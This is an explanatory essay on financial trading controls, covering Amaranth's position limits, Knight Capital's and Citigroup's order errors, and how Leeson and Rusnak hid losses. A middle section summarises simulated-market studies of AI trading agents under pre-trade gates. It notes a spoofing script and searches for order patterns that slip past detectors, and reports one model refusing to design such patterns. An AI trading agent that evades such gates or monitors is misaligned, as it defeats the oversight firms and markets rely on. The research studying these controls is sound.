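In 2006, the $8 billion hedge fund Amaranth Advisors bet heavily that the price of natural gas for winter delivery would rise relative to gas for summer delivery. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) reconstructed the fund's trades from the records of two exchanges. NYMEX was a regulated futures exchange. ICE, an electronic exchange that Congress had exempted from regular oversight in 2000, had no position limits. Traders used ICE's gas swaps in the same way as NYMEX's futures, and the prices of the two moved together.

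NYMEX limited positions to 1,000 contracts during the last three days of trading but had raised Amaranth's limit to 2,500 under a hedge exemption. Amaranth exceeded that limit by 1,146 contracts in February and 863 in May, and received a warning letter each time. It also exceeded its accountability levels nearly every month. The standard level was 12,000 contracts, but NYMEX repeatedly raised it for Amaranth, and in June an official recommended 40,000.

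The size of Amaranth's share depended on what NYMEX compared it with. In June the fund held 46 percent of the open August futures, but only 22 percent of all August contracts on NYMEX once options and swaps were included. NYMEX relied on the lower figure and took no action. It also had no routine access to positions on ICE. On July 24, when it reviewed Amaranth again, the actual position looked like this, with minus signs for bets on a lower price:

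| Delivery month | On NYMEX | On ICE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | −54,074 | −16,879 | −70,953 |
| October 2006 | +24,136 | −21,881 | +2,255 |
| January 2007 | +48,692 | +25,605 | +74,297 |

NYMEX could see only about two thirds of Amaranth's January position. In October, what NYMEX could see overstated Amaranth's net position, because the fund's contracts on ICE offset most of it.

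On August 8, NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its September position, which was about 45 percent of the open futures. NYMEX was generally comfortable with up to about a third. Amaranth had already begun moving the position into October, where its bet on a lower price grew from 47,995 futures on August 7 to 73,210 on August 9. NYMEX ordered it to cut the October position too. By August 11 Amaranth had cut its September futures to about 22,000, and NYMEX was satisfied.

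But Amaranth had replaced the contracts with swaps on ICE, and it soon began adding more. By August 29, the last day of trading for September gas, its combined September position had reached 104,707 contracts, almost 50% larger than in July. Each one-cent change in the price now changed the position's value by more than $10 million.

That day the September price jumped by about 60 cents in the last hour, and Amaranth lost nearly $600 million. Its margin requirement rose by $944 million on August 30 and exceeded $3 billion by September 8. Amaranth had been supporting the price of winter gas by buying more of it, and could no longer afford to. March gas cost $2.49 more than April gas on August 25, but only 58 cents more by September 21. Amaranth's gas positions lost more than $2 billion between late August and mid-September, and the fund had to sell everything. A news report, *Amaranth distorted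 US natgas prices* (2007), puts its total losses on gas at $6.4 billion.

### Does a cap only move the exposure?

In this case it did. Brian Hunter, Amaranth's chief energy trader, had told another trader in April that a nice thing about ICE was that "there are no expiration limits like Nymex clearing". The order also left NYMEX with less information than before, because more of the position was now on ICE, where NYMEX could not see it.

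Moving to ICE was easy because it offered nearly the same contract in a market of similar size. Few traders have such a close substitute, and regulators can count substitutes toward the same limit. US federal limits now generally apply to a trader's total position across exchanges, including swaps with the same terms and some contracts on foreign exchanges. For example, a wheat trader who reaches the limit in Chicago can't get around it by buying an identical swap.

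Natural gas is the main exception. The spot-month limit of 2,000 cash-settled contracts applies separately to each exchange and to swaps traded outside the exchanges. A trader who holds no contracts for physical delivery may hold up to 10,000 in each place, or 30,000 across two exchanges and the swap market. Gas still has no federal limit in later months, where Amaranth held its winter bets.

Swaps can also fall outside the limit if their terms differ slightly from those of the futures contract. Most count only if their delivery date is less than a day from the future's, or less than two days for gas. The CFTC can include other swaps if a trader willfully used them to evade the limit, but then it has to prove intent, which enforcing a position limit doesn't otherwise require.

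A wider rule may also push trading to places regulators can see even less. The Republican staff of the Senate subcommittee supported regulating ICE but warned that traders might move to private deals arranged by phone, which are much harder to monitor. This is a good reason to require reports of positions in all markets before imposing a tight cap in any of them. Amaranth's bank, JPMorgan Chase, had a combined figure because it handled Amaranth's margin for both exchanges, and it was alarmed by mid-August, when the requirement reached $2 billion. NYMEX was responsible for the limits but had no combined figure.

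Regulators also disagree about who should set the limits. In the European Union, national regulators set position limits for commodities using a common method. Britain has given this job to the trading venues, and the German energy company RWE wants the EU to do the same, according to *EU lags UK on commodity position limits* (Tunstead, 2026). An exchange knows its own contracts well and can react quickly, but NYMEX kept raising Amaranth's levels despite that knowledge. An exchange also earns fees from large traders, so a regulator should at least set a ceiling and add up positions across venues.

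### Do position limits keep prices in order?

The subcommittee's majority concluded that Amaranth had distorted gas prices. The gap between March and April prices jumped on days when Amaranth bought heavily and shrank sharply when the fund collapsed, although supply and demand had hardly changed. Other traders called the earlier prices "ridiculous". Georgia's municipal gas authority, which bought half its winter gas in advance that spring and summer, told the subcommittee that its customers had lost $18 million compared with later market prices.

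The Republican staff were less certain. They said prices may have fallen because the hurricane season passed without a major storm and forecasters expected a warm winter. At times Amaranth also seemed to be reacting to prices rather than driving them. Amaranth's trading and the weather probably both moved prices, since a fund holding 40 percent of the open winter contracts on NYMEX could hardly trade without affecting them.

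Even if the majority is right, the case shows only that a very large holder can move prices. It doesn't show that a limit would have prevented this. A better test would compare similar contracts with and without limits, which is impossible with a single collapse.

A strict limit could also have kept out the traders who were correcting the price. On August 29 the hedge fund Centaurus thought September gas was too cheap compared with October gas and bet nearly 12,000 contracts on the gap closing. Its buying helped close the gap but also contributed to the 60-cent jump in the last hour, which the subcommittee considered artificial. Applying NYMEX's limit of 1,000 contracts to both exchanges would have ruled out Centaurus's bet as well as Amaranth's position.

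In its 2020 rulemaking, the CFTC read the law as requiring it to find a limit necessary before setting one, and it set federal limits outside the spot month for only nine agricultural contracts. The case for limits is strongest close to delivery, when a large holder can exploit a shortage and other traders have little time to respond. Months earlier, sellers can still find more supplies and other traders can bet against a distorted price, so an accountability level may be enough if the exchange can see the whole position and is willing to order the trader to reduce it.

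## Blocking an order before it takes effect

NYMEX told Amaranth to cut its position only after the fund had built it. A hard limit works earlier, by rejecting any order that would take a position over the limit. Automated trading depends on hard limits because orders go out too fast for anyone to review.

### What the rules require

Most investors cannot send orders to a US stock exchange themselves and have to go through a broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, therefore made brokers responsible for checking orders when it adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in 2010. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that refuse:

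- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold
- orders with an implausible price or size, whether singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates
- orders for securities that the person may not trade

Suppose a broker lets a customer commit up to $10 million. The customer has already used $9 million and now sends an order for $2 million. The order's price and size are normal, but the broker has to refuse it because it would bring the total to $11 million.

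The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that connects its own trading program to an exchange through a broker therefore cannot raise its own limit or switch off the checks. The broker may hand certain legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better. But the broker providing access must keep control of the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the controls. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

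The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, puts similar duties on firms that trade by algorithm. They must block orders outside a set price range and orders of unusual value or volume, and cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may still send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the order first, and a designated person must authorise it.

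RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it is connected to. It does not undo completed trades. If a faulty program has bought $30 million of shares and has orders for another $70 million waiting, the kill function cancels the waiting orders, but the firm still holds the $30 million of shares. Someone also has to stop the program, or it will send new orders. When orders execute within a fraction of a second, there may be almost nothing left to cancel, so a kill function is a poor substitute for a limit.

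### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the Market Access Rule for about a year when its order router malfunctioned on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

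The router split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges until it had filled the parent order. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled. Nobody tested afterwards whether Power Peg still worked.

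In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not have a second person check the installation, and no written procedure required it.

On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not look at them.

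When trading began, the eighth server received customer orders with the reused setting and started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system detected when the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router, so Power Peg kept sending more orders. Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made things worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too.

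In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million on its gross position, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight's positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so the account probably passed its limit within seconds. The eventual loss of $460 million was about 7 percent of the value of the positions. At that rate, a $2 million position would have lost $140,000. The loss under a hard limit would have been somewhat larger, because some orders would already have been on their way, but still a tiny fraction of the actual loss.

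Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened. But the monitoring screen did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. It sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight already had an automatic stop for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build one. There may have been a reason not to put one on this account, since stopping the whole router whenever a miscellaneous account passed $2 million could have interrupted business for thousands of customers over a bookkeeping problem. The SEC's order suggests the more precise check of comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next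 child order must be a mistake. This check needs no risk model and would almost never stop a legitimate trade.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. It paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013).

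### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup had hard limits that worked, but it relied on a trader to respect its most important limit. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the order system's field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the sale's value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

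Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Each described the case in a *Final Notice* (2024). The table shows how the orders moved through the bank's systems.

| What happened | Orders | Value (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system cancelled some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
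| The trading system did not accept others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended others after they had begun to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The order system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single box with room for 18 lines. Of the warnings, 65 came from hard limits, which the trader could not override. The rest came from soft limits, and one click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed them all, even if the trader had not scrolled down.

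The hard limits applied to each company's shares separately, with a maximum of $2 billion. A basket of 349 companies could therefore reach nearly $700 billion without breaking them. The desk's $100 million limit on the whole basket was a soft one. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London.

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader, using another system, noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders, 14 minutes after sending them. An index of European shares fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The bank had two teams to monitor such trades. One was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

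Both regulators criticised the design of the warning box, but a clearer one might well have failed too. People who see many warnings about ordinary trades get used to dismissing them. After dismissing the warnings, the trader clicked OK on a final confirmation that gave the total as about $196 billion.

A hard limit has to be high enough for the largest legitimate trade, so it can also let through large mistakes. Citigroup's New York limit was $4 billion in 2022, and the bank introduced the same limit in London after the incident. That limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it would let through a basket nearly 70 times as large as the one the trader wanted. The $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold by mistake is also well below the limit.

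The bank would do better to hold orders between $100 million and $4 billion until a second person releases them. It could then keep the lower limit tight without losing unusual but genuine business. RTS 6 already takes this approach to orders that a firm's controls have blocked.

The second person should also control the limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup's equity derivatives traders had changed the maximum order value in another system 985 times in about a year without the approval that the bank's policy required. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, the bank also raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5 percent to 15 percent, and it did not review the new threshold until after the incident.

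### Many small orders instead of a large one

Citigroup's limit on each company did not catch the total size of the basket. A limit on each order likewise misses the combined size of several orders sent one after another. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market. They distinguish a gate, which checks an order before it reaches the market and can refuse it, from a detector, which reviews orders afterwards and raises an alert.

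The simpler gate blocks any order for more than twice the quantity normally available at the best price. If that quantity is 10 lots (a lot is a standard trading unit), the limit is 20 lots, so the gate blocks a single order for 60 lots but allows six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. A stricter gate also caps the total size of a trader's waiting orders on each side of the market. If that cap is also 20 lots, the gate allows the first two of the six orders and blocks the third.

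To see how much this matters, Nandi and colleagues wrote a script that imitates spoofing. It places six 10-lot orders to buy, which makes demand look strong and can push up the price. It then sells two lots, cancels whatever is left of the six orders, and does the same in the other direction. Over 40 simulated sessions, the script earned exactly as much with the simpler gate as with no gate, but with the cap on the total it lost money on average.

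That result depends on how strongly prices react to waiting orders. When the researchers used price reactions estimated from Intel and Microsoft shares, the cap removed only about half of what the script gained by moving the price. They also had a program search for order patterns that would trigger none of the rules for suspicious trading, and it found some that still gained from moving the price under the cap.

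#### What the gates did to two Claude models

Nandi and colleagues also ran 1,680 sessions in which an Anthropic AI model did the trading, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model could place or cancel orders once a minute. It had one of two legitimate tasks, either buying 40 lots cheaply or acting as a market maker, which means offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference between the two prices. Some sessions had a gate, and in half of the sessions the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

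Neither model tried anything like the spoofing script. The only alerts came from market-making sessions in which a model's new order matched one of its own waiting orders, so that it traded with itself. Without a gate or a reminder, this happened in 10 of Sonnet's 30 sessions. With a gate, the number fell to zero for both models.

The zero is weak evidence of how the models behaved, because the gates refuse every order that would trade with the same account. Sonnet still submitted 16 such orders, which the gate refused. A firm that looks only at alerts would conclude that its agent had stopped making this mistake, so it should also record refused orders.

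The stricter gate also reduced legitimate business. Sonnet's two-sided fills (the smaller of the amounts it bought and sold) fell by about 15 percent. The cap on the total accounted for only 9 of the 89 refused orders, while 63 broke a rule against having orders at more than two prices on the same side. A firm that wanted to recover the lost business should therefore look at that rule first and could probably leave the cap alone.

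Caps that are too tight restrict legitimate trading. Nandi and colleagues tested caps on scripts that imitate legitimate traders. Two scripts that gradually bought or sold a large quantity were almost unaffected by a cap of twice the normal quantity. When the researchers halved the cap, one script completed 20 percentage points less of its order and the other 8 points less. The cap also shut out the large market makers almost completely.

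The reminder in the instructions was less reliable than the gates. It reduced the number of ungated sessions in which Sonnet traded with itself from 10 to 2, with no detectable loss of business. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and adding it made Haiku trade less with no detectable benefit.

The Sonnet samples are small, with only 30 sessions for each combination of gate and reminder. The experiment tested two models from one company, and neither was trying to get around the gate. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design order patterns that would escape the detectors, it refused all 240 times. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what the gates block and cost, but weak evidence of how well they would stop a capable agent that wanted to evade them.

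### Why a breach should stop an agent and not make it sell

Small orders can also add up without anyone planning it, when many agents react to the same news. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studies this in a simulated market with up to 800 agents. Wang and Saxena first gave three language models 300 shares of a company and an unsourced headline about an investigation into its accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares at once.

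Wang and Saxena then filled a market with agents that made the same decisions, each holding 300 shares worth $100 apiece. Almost any pre-trade check would allow an order for 300 shares. But together, 400 agents held 120,000 shares, and most of their orders arrived within four minutes. The price fell by nearly 10 percent on average before recovering. When a single seller sold the same number of shares over ten minutes in a market without agents, the price fell by only 2.6 percent.

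The researchers tested two controls that do not depend on the language model. A freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall in the price. Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 percent. The table shows the average deepest fall in the price with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions. In the last column, a large seller starts a crash that would happen even without the agents.

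| | Fake headline | Crash started by a large seller |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents with the freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with both | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The hard limits work less well in the headline crash because most agents sell before they have lost anything. In the other crash, the price has already fallen when the agents start to sell, so the loss limit stops them in time.

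Many investors instead use a loss limit as an instruction to sell once the loss reaches a certain size. Wang and Saxena tried this with the same 3 percent threshold, and in 400 of 450 simulated shocks the price fell by more than half. The first sales pushed the price down, which took more agents over their threshold, and their sales pushed it down further. The freeze did not help, because these automatic sales bypassed it. An agent that has to stop trading does not add to these sales, so Wang and Saxena recommend that a breach halt the agent and leave its position alone.

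A halt leaves the owner holding a position that is losing money. Wang and Saxena tested the case where the bad news is true and the company is worth 8 percent less. Without controls, sales by the agents pushed the price far below the new value, and the agents' owners were 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had not sold. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price settled close to the new value.

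The argument for halting is weaker for a single agent with a small position in a busy market, where a forced sale would hardly move the price. The spiral requires many agents that hold the same share and have similar thresholds. When the agents decided at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5 percent in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, compared with every run before. With 600 agents, it did so in 97 percent of runs.

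But whoever deploys an agent usually can't know how many others are running the same model with the same threshold. Halting is therefore the better default, as long as someone is available to decide what to do with the position. That person can still sell it gradually.

The freeze also stops some harmless trading. In an hour without any shock, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times, because their own trades moved the price. In the simulation, the pause that US exchanges use for large price moves did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, which was also falling. Relying on the exchange instead of the freeze would therefore have avoided these halts, but it would not have stopped trading after the headline.

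Developers of trading agents have been slow to add such controls. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic designs and found that none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the language model. These designs are research prototypes that cannot place real orders by themselves, but anyone who connects one to a brokerage account would have to add the limits.

### When the gate has the wrong figures

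A gate cannot enforce a limit if the numbers it compares are wrong. Suppose the wheat trader holds 300 December contracts, the most the bank allows, and enters a fictitious sale of 200. The order system now calculates a position of 100 and lets the trader buy another 200. The real position is then 500 contracts, even though the gate has refused every order that appeared to break the limit.

Figures can be wrong without anyone being dishonest. At Citigroup, a data feed was down on the morning of the mistake, so the order system had no price for the share index and used −1 instead. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to sell $58 million and took the figure as confirmation. The soft limit on the whole basket also needed the missing price, so its warning showed only that the system could not find the value.

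A gate should refuse an order when a figure needed to check it is missing. This rule is easy to program and would have stopped Citigroup's basket. Guarding against a figure that is wrong but plausible is much harder. The gate can read an order's size from the order itself, so that figure is fairly safe. The trader's total position is more vulnerable because it depends on records of earlier trades, but the gate needs that total to catch a trader who splits a large order into small ones.

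One solution is for the gate to keep its own count of the orders it has let through, where the trader cannot edit it. The wheat trader's fictitious sale would not change that count, because no such order passed through the gate. But the count would also miss real trades made by phone or through another broker. To include those, the gate has to use the bank's books, and someone other than the trader must keep them.

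## Keeping the trader away from the records

A trader who also keeps the bank's books can falsify them to appear to be within any limit. Banks try to prevent this through segregation of duties, meaning that traders do not record, value or settle trades. Barings did not separate these jobs in Singapore, and its collapse in 1995 is the standard example of the danger.

Two official inquiries reconstructed what happened. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) presented Britain's findings in July. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, two accountants appointed by Singapore's finance ministry, reported that October. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that Leeson had declined to cooperate with the British investigators and that legal obstacles had kept some Singapore documents from them (Hansard, 1995).

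### One man for both jobs

Barings' Singapore futures company began trading on SIMEX, the local futures exchange, on July 1, 1992. Leeson ran both its trading and its settlements. According to Brown and Steenbeek's *Doubling*, Barings saw no need to separate the two because the office would only carry out orders from other Barings companies for their clients. This made some sense, since a company that sends an order can compare the result with what it asked for. But by early 1993 Leeson was also trading with the bank's own money, and he kept both jobs.

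His main task was arbitrage between SIMEX and the Osaka exchange, both of which offered futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares. When the prices differed, he was supposed to buy the cheaper contract and sell the same amount of the more expensive one. If the index then fell, a gain on one exchange would make up for the loss on the other. He could build large positions this way, but they had to cancel out, so his net limit was effectively zero. He had no authority to sell options, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that reproduces tables from the British inquiry.

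On July 3, 1992, Leeson opened account 88888. The Singapore company's system described it as an error account, where traders hold small mistaken trades until they can close them, normally the same day. SIMEX's system listed it as a client account of Barings in London. Around July 8, Leeson had a systems consultant remove it from the daily activity reports sent to London. He left it in the file used to estimate margin, perhaps because the office needed that figure to know how much to pay SIMEX. London received both the reports and the margin file in this form until the collapse.

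### How the false records worked

Suppose Leeson bought 1,000 Nikkei contracts on SIMEX for the account of Barings' Tokyo company and sold nothing in Osaka. Tokyo's report for the day would have shown an unmatched position of 1,000 contracts, a breach. So about thirty seconds before the market closed, he sold the contracts from Tokyo's account and bought them for account 88888. Tokyo's report then showed no unmatched position, and London's reports left out account 88888.

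Some of these transfers were real trades on the exchange. SIMEX let a member act as both buyer and seller if the member first called out the price three times and nobody else took it. Leeson had other transfers entered only in the books, which had the same effect on the reports.

A transfer on the exchange had to be made at the market price, so it moved the position but not any loss that Tokyo's account had already made. Leeson had his settlements staff change the price afterwards. On January 26, 1995, account 88888 bought 16,276 contracts from Tokyo's arbitrage account at 18,210, but the staff recorded an average price of 18,378. Each point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the 168-point difference gave the arbitrage account an extra ¥1,367 million, or about $14 million, at the expense of account 88888. The staff also split the trade into several smaller ones at different prices, to make it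 look like a day of successful arbitrage. Five trades altered this way within a week added ¥2,245 million to the arbitrage account's results.

SIMEX was harder to deceive, because it could see account 88888 and demanded margin on it. To reduce the margin, Leeson had his staff enter fictitious trades at the end of the day and reverse them when the market opened the next morning. If the account held 20,000 contracts and the staff entered a false sale of 15,000, SIMEX's computer would calculate margin on only 5,000.

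Leeson also had to get past the accountants, who look at balances at the end of a month or year. At the end of September 1992, he asked Barings' London securities company for a payment. It arrived on October 1, but he recorded it as received on September 30 to cover the account's deficit at the month's end. In most months from February 1993, he had false entries made on the last day of the month and reversed the next day, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a later court case. The office normally kept a blue copy of each customer statement, but staff had a standing order from Leeson to shred the blue copy for account 88888 and give him the original. Gleeson (1995) reported this in *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months*, using a confidential document prepared for the bank's administrators.

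Leeson could hide losses in the books, but he still had to pay SIMEX in cash. He told London that the exchange was making "advance margin calls", supposedly demands for extra deposits during the day when prices were volatile. He said Barings had to pay for clients in other time zones because they could not pay quickly enough. He also said, truthfully, that arbitrage required margin on two exchanges. He asked for round sums, and nobody in London fully matched them with the positions they were meant to support. Gleeson reported that the unmatched amount grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on February 24, 1995.

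### The positions London did not see

By the end of February 1995, the reports and the hidden account differed enormously. The table expresses all futures positions in SIMEX-sized contracts.

| | Reported to London | Held in account 88888 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225 futures | 30,112 bought, supposedly matched by sales on the other exchange | 61,039 bought |
| Japanese government bond futures | 15,940 sold, supposedly matched by purchases | 28,034 sold |
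| Nikkei 225 options | None | 70,892 sold |

The Nikkei position was 49 percent of the open interest in the March 1995 contract and 24 percent in the June contract. Almost any report that included account 88888 would have shown that the bank was making a huge bet on Japanese shares. The reports London did receive showed that the bank had no net position.

The false prices had a similar effect on reported profits.

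| Period | Reported result | Actual result | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million profit | £21 million loss | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million profit | £185 million loss | £208 million |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million profit | £619 million loss | £827 million |

Closing the positions brought the loss to £927 million. Most of it came in the last few weeks, when share prices fell after the Kobe earthquake of January 17 and Leeson kept enlarging his losing position. The Singapore inspectors found that the losses at the end of January were only about a quarter of the eventual total. Brown and Steenbeek think Barings could probably have absorbed a loss of that size and remained independent. This seems plausible, since a quarter of £827 million is about £207 million, and the group had recorded capital of around £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank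 of Australia. Leeson had been hiding trades for two and a half years by then, so Barings could have caught him very late and still survived.

### What others knew

Barings' London office had some of the evidence in its own files. The Singapore inspectors found that details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades had reached Barings' London securities company every day for three years, according to WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades*. Managers in London also knew how much cash they were sending. They generally believed they were lending it to clients, which would have meant lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. The bank's credit committee never formally reviewed these loans, Clarke told Parliament.

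In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors called Leeson's two jobs "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They wanted him to stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and approving the reconciliations of the company's records with those of SIMEX and the bank. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect", but Leeson kept all of them. Senior managers also decided that Singapore did not have enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

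On January 5, 1995, SIMEX asked the Singapore office about a $100 million discrepancy in margin for account 88888 (Eisenhammer, 1995, *Barings was warned twice about disaster*). Six days later a senior SIMEX official wrote to Jones that Leeson's absence was not an acceptable reason for the lack of an adequate explanation. On February 8 the exchange raised its concerns with two officials from London, who reportedly assured it that Barings had enough credit to meet its obligations (Los Angeles Times, 1995). The Singapore inspectors later criticised SIMEX for taking Barings' assurances at face value.

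The outside auditors mostly saw the books that Leeson had prepared for them. Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore firm considered the company's controls satisfactory in 1994. In January 1995 it asked about $75 million that a US firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, appeared to owe Barings. Leeson had used this fictitious debt to cover the year-end deficit in account 88888. The auditors received a forged confirmation, and Barings' managers later described the matter to colleagues as an "operational error".

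Deloitte & Touche had audited the first two years, and the High Court in London ruled in 2003 that it had been negligent. It should not have accepted the backdated payment of October 1992. It should also have asked why the company's 1993 accounts showed less margin held for customers than SIMEX was due to return. Customers had to deposit more with Barings than Barings had to pass on, so the margin held for customers should have been the larger amount. The shortfall suggested that the company was trading for itself.

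However, the judge did not blame Deloitte for failing to look for open positions in account 88888, because an auditor could reasonably assume that an account with a zero balance had none. He also found that small brokers in Singapore commonly had one person in charge of both trading and settlement, and that this increased the risk only slightly. The internal auditors took a much more serious view of the arrangement, but the judge was considering what an outside auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, when the business was much smaller. He also found that Deloitte's procedures would have detected any unauthorised trading unless someone had fraudulently reduced the balances to zero, which Leeson was able to do because he ran the settlements department.

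### One man or the management?

Clarke first described the collapse as a specific incident "centred on one rogue trader in Singapore", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. When he presented the British inquiry's report in July 1995, he added that serious failures of control and managerial confusion had kept Barings from noticing. Lord Eatwell, a Labour peer who opened a debate on the report that week, thought this account was still incomplete and also blamed "a rogue management and a rogue regulatory system", according to Hansard (1995). Peter Baring, the bank's chairman, later told a parliamentary committee that "we were deceived", The Independent reported.

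The Singapore inspectors went further than the British ones and accused Peter Norris, the chief executive of Barings' investment bank, and James Bax, its senior manager in Singapore, of trying to play down the $75 million discrepancy and discourage an independent investigation. Both men denied this, but the inspectors rejected their denials, according to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*. The inspectors also thought senior managers could have not known about account 88888 only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth".

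The accusation of a cover-up deserves some caution, because the British investigators did not reach the same conclusion and Singapore had a reason to emphasise the bank's failings over its own exchange's. Before either report came out, The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* described what looked like a clear attempt by the Singapore authorities to do this.

The case against management holds even without a conspiracy. The High Court found that by the end of April 1994, Deloitte's negligence was no longer an effective cause of the losses, because London was itself enabling the fraud by sending money without investigating. It cut the damages for earlier losses by 50 to 80 percent because Barings was also at fault. Barings had claimed more than £1 billion and won just over £1.5 million, according to 7KBW's *Barings -v- Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a note by the chambers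 of some of Deloitte's barristers. Leeson was responsible for the deception, but the managers had left him in charge of the records for months after their own auditors told them not to.

### A trader who supplied the prices

A separate back office, which Barings lacked, does not always stop a trader from hiding losses. Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB), had separate front, middle and back offices, but its currency trader John Rusnak still hid losses of $691.2 million. The Ludwig report describes the case (Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group, *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc*, 2002).

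Rusnak seems to have started hiding losses around 1997, after he wrongly bet that the Japanese yen would rise. He entered fictitious options in the trading system. These looked like valuable assets and seemed to reduce the risk of his real positions. He also found ways to influence the calculations that other people made from the bank's records.

Allfirst's policy required the back office to value positions at prices that did not come from the traders. In 2000 a middle-office analyst proposed a spreadsheet that would take exchange rates directly from the data provider Reuters. Rusnak said he needed access to the rates to monitor his VaR, and suggested supplying them from one of his own files. The analyst agreed, and the rates then went from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his personal computer, and from there to a database that all three offices used.

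If Rusnak held yen worth $100 million and the yen fell by 1 percent, he would lose $1 million, five times his monthly stop-loss limit of $200,000. But if the database showed a fall of only 0.1 percent, the bank would record a loss of $100,000, and he would appear to be within the limit. The middle office could miss the breach even with a complete and accurate list of his positions and correct arithmetic. In practice, Rusnak mostly falsified forward points, the difference between the current exchange rate and the rate for later delivery.

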